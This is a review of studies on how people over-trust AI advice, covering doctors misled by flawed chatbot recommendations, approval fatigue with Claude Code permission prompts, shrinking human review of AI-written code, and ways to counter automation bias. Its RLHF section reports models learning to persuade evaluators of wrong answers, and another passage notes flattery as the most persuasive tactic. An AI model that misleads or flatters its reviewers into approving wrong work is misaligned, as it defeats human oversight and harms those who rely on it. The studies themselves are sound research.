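*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer to each puzzle is wrong. Participants could consult an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the AI followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

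The 79.8% covers only the times people chose to consult the AI, which may have been mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve. Even so, they followed right advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, which suggests that they did little checking.

People might learn from experience which advisers to distrust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, the first with 123 students. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. For the first four discussions, the researchers told the AI to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how much the participant still relied on the AI.

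| | AI that had always been right | AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each discussion | persuaded them 67% of the time | persuaded them 21% of the time |
| Participants did not see the correct answers | persuaded them 38% of the time | persuaded them 48% of the time |

Participants learned to distrust the bad adviser only if they saw the correct answers. Otherwise, they trusted it at least as much as the good one, even after it had argued for four wrong answers in a row. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the experiment comparing AI and human advisers, the AIs persuaded participants 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

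The questions were so hard that 90 other students who answered them alone got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to check the AI against. The experiment is a poor guide to how people handle advice on familiar subjects, but a fairly good one to how they might handle advice from an AI that knows much more than they do.

### Doctors with a wrong second opinion

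Doctors have the expert knowledge to check an AI's advice, and a strong reason to do so. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

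The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The errors affected only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 23 percentage points, twice the average difference. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below its baseline without advice.

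Experience helps people reject wrong AI advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong so often.

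AI advice can also improve doctors' decisions overall while leading them into some new mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

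In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They gave it up in only 2 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in 15 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Checking the sources protected them well against advice that looked unsupported, but made wrong advice more convincing when a source seemed relevant.

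Two studies of pathologists found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with an AI's help. They switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times. In 29 of those cases they corrected an error, and in 38, about 7% of all assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more frequent, but it made them larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting its error.

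These low figures are shares of all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right. The 12 cases in the lung trial are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, which is about 2% of all decisions but 35% of the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

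A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system would reasonably use the lower figure, which reflects how many patients the mistakes affect. But if an AI gives thousands of good recommendations and one disastrous one, the chance that its reader follows the disastrous one is closer to the higher figure, and a long record of good advice does not lower it.

Errors also get through in routine work. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a test in which an AI summarized 100 hospital stays. Junior doctors edited the AI summaries less than those written by physicians, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI summaries.

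### Approving commands and plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

A research vendor working for Anthropic tested how carefully people read approval requests by hiring 1,053 professional testers and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's engineers call this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

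The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that people check badly. Still, many users had already decided the requests weren't worth reading. About 62% of users had turned them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

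Users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan, and reject 39% of plans. Plans appear less often than permission requests and describe something the user cares about, so users may well read them more closely. This is encouraging for AI that only advises, since its output is more like a plan than a command. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were harmful. Many users may have just wanted the job done another way, and they could still approve a plan with a hidden danger if it matched what they asked for.

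### When the work outgrows its reviewers

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as "pull requests", which colleagues can review before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure.

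The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages don't reflect growth in the total number of pull requests. For every 100 in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

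Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether an AI wrote it.

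When people do review AI-written code, they seem to be at least as strict as they are with human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more comments from people than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The main problem seems to be a shortage of reviewers, which explains why more and more code is merged without human review.

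### What a flat revert rate can show

Quality at the company did not obviously fall with less human review. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence because it measures the decisions of the review process that had changed. If reviewers become more lenient, more bad code gets merged and the merge rate stays high. Reverts are better evidence, since they come later and often mean somebody found a problem. If the company had started merging many changes that soon broke something, developers would have had to revert more of them.

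But a revert rate counts only the faults that people notice. Suppose 4% of proposed changes contain a serious fault. Careful reviewers catch half of these, so 2% reach the product, and developers later notice and undo half of those, or 1%. If the reviewers stop catching faults, all 4% reach the product, but because fewer people have read the code, developers notice only a quarter of them, which is again 1%. The revert rate is the same, but the unnoticed faults have tripled from 1% to 3% of proposed changes.

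Nothing in the data shows that this happened. Automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as the people they replaced, which would explain the flat revert rates equally well. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that revert rates cover only a short period and miss many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. The label the company used to mark AI-written code may also be applied more often to safer changes. For advice with delayed effects, such as a plan that weakens a power grid over ten years, a year of normal results would be even weaker evidence.

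### Training on what people approve

In these experiments, the researchers either chose the wrong answers or left the AI to make its own mistakes. Developers can also unintentionally train an AI to be good at convincing people of wrong answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, concluded that rewarding a model this way teaches it to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it is wrong.

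They also tested perfect rewards. They trained one model to answer questions, rewarding only correct answers, and another to write programs, rewarding only those that passed every test. Both became more accurate, but people's approval of their work rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and many evaluators chose "unsure".

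The evaluators' approval was therefore a poor guide to correctness. They approved of wrong answers from a model that had learned to please them, and gave little more approval to a model that was right more often. A design that rewards an AI for its reader's approval relies on the same kind of judgment.

Users can also approve of an AI that takes decisions away from them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But moderate and severe cases received a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation.

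In some of these conversations, users asked for ready-made messages to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seemed to send them with few or no changes. Some later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The share of moderate and severe cases in the feedback data appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did afterwards.

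### People who ignore the advice

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites mixed evidence on how readily people follow AI advice. In one study, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. In another, few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. How close they ended up to the recommendation depended mostly on how close they had been before they saw it. Someone who started 10 points further from it than another person typically ended about 9 points further away. The advice therefore did little to narrow these gaps, and adding a written rationale made no detectable difference.

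This is good evidence that people can resist AI advice, but filtering it also requires accepting good advice. Someone who ignores all advice is safe from harmful recommendations but gets nothing from helpful ones. For an advisory AI to be both safe and useful, people have to tell harmful advice from helpful advice.

### What helps people reject bad advice

Immediate feedback has the clearest effect. Only participants who received it learned to distrust a consistently wrong AI. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people worked on Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Half of them received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment doesn't show how much the bonus and the feedback each contributed,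 and even the group that received both accepted many wrong answers.

Feedback is also hardest to get on the questions where people most need it. A programmer can run a test within seconds, but a government that follows an AI's economic plan may wait years to learn whether the plan was good, and even then may not know what would have happened otherwise.

Warnings about specific recommendations can help people filter AI advice. In a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating it received from three other language models. These physicians scored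 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The traffic light works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. Models trained on similar data may share many errors. A physician who simply follows the light is trusting three other AIs instead of the first one.

Slowing the AI down may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI's messages to human length and speed, its effect on people's attitudes fell by 4.2 points. Designers could easily impose such a limit on an output channel, and nobody has to identify the false claims for it to work. But the experiment both shortened and delayed the messages, so it doesn't show that a delay alone would be enough. It also measured how much people's attitudes changed, and didn't test whether they became better at rejecting false claims in particular.

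Explanations are a less reliable aid. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when each recommendation came with a visual explanation. The dermatologists had a similar experience with sources, since a source that seems to support a wrong answer can be worse than none.

Another common suggestion is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The dermatologists did this and improved, but the study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show that the order mattered. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tried both orders. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The trial didn't show that doctors working with the AI did better than the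 AI alone in either order.

The trial compared average performance on a set of cases. A doctor who adds nothing to the average may still catch a rare recommendation that would have killed a patient, so the result is not enough reason on its own for a hospital to stop asking the doctor.
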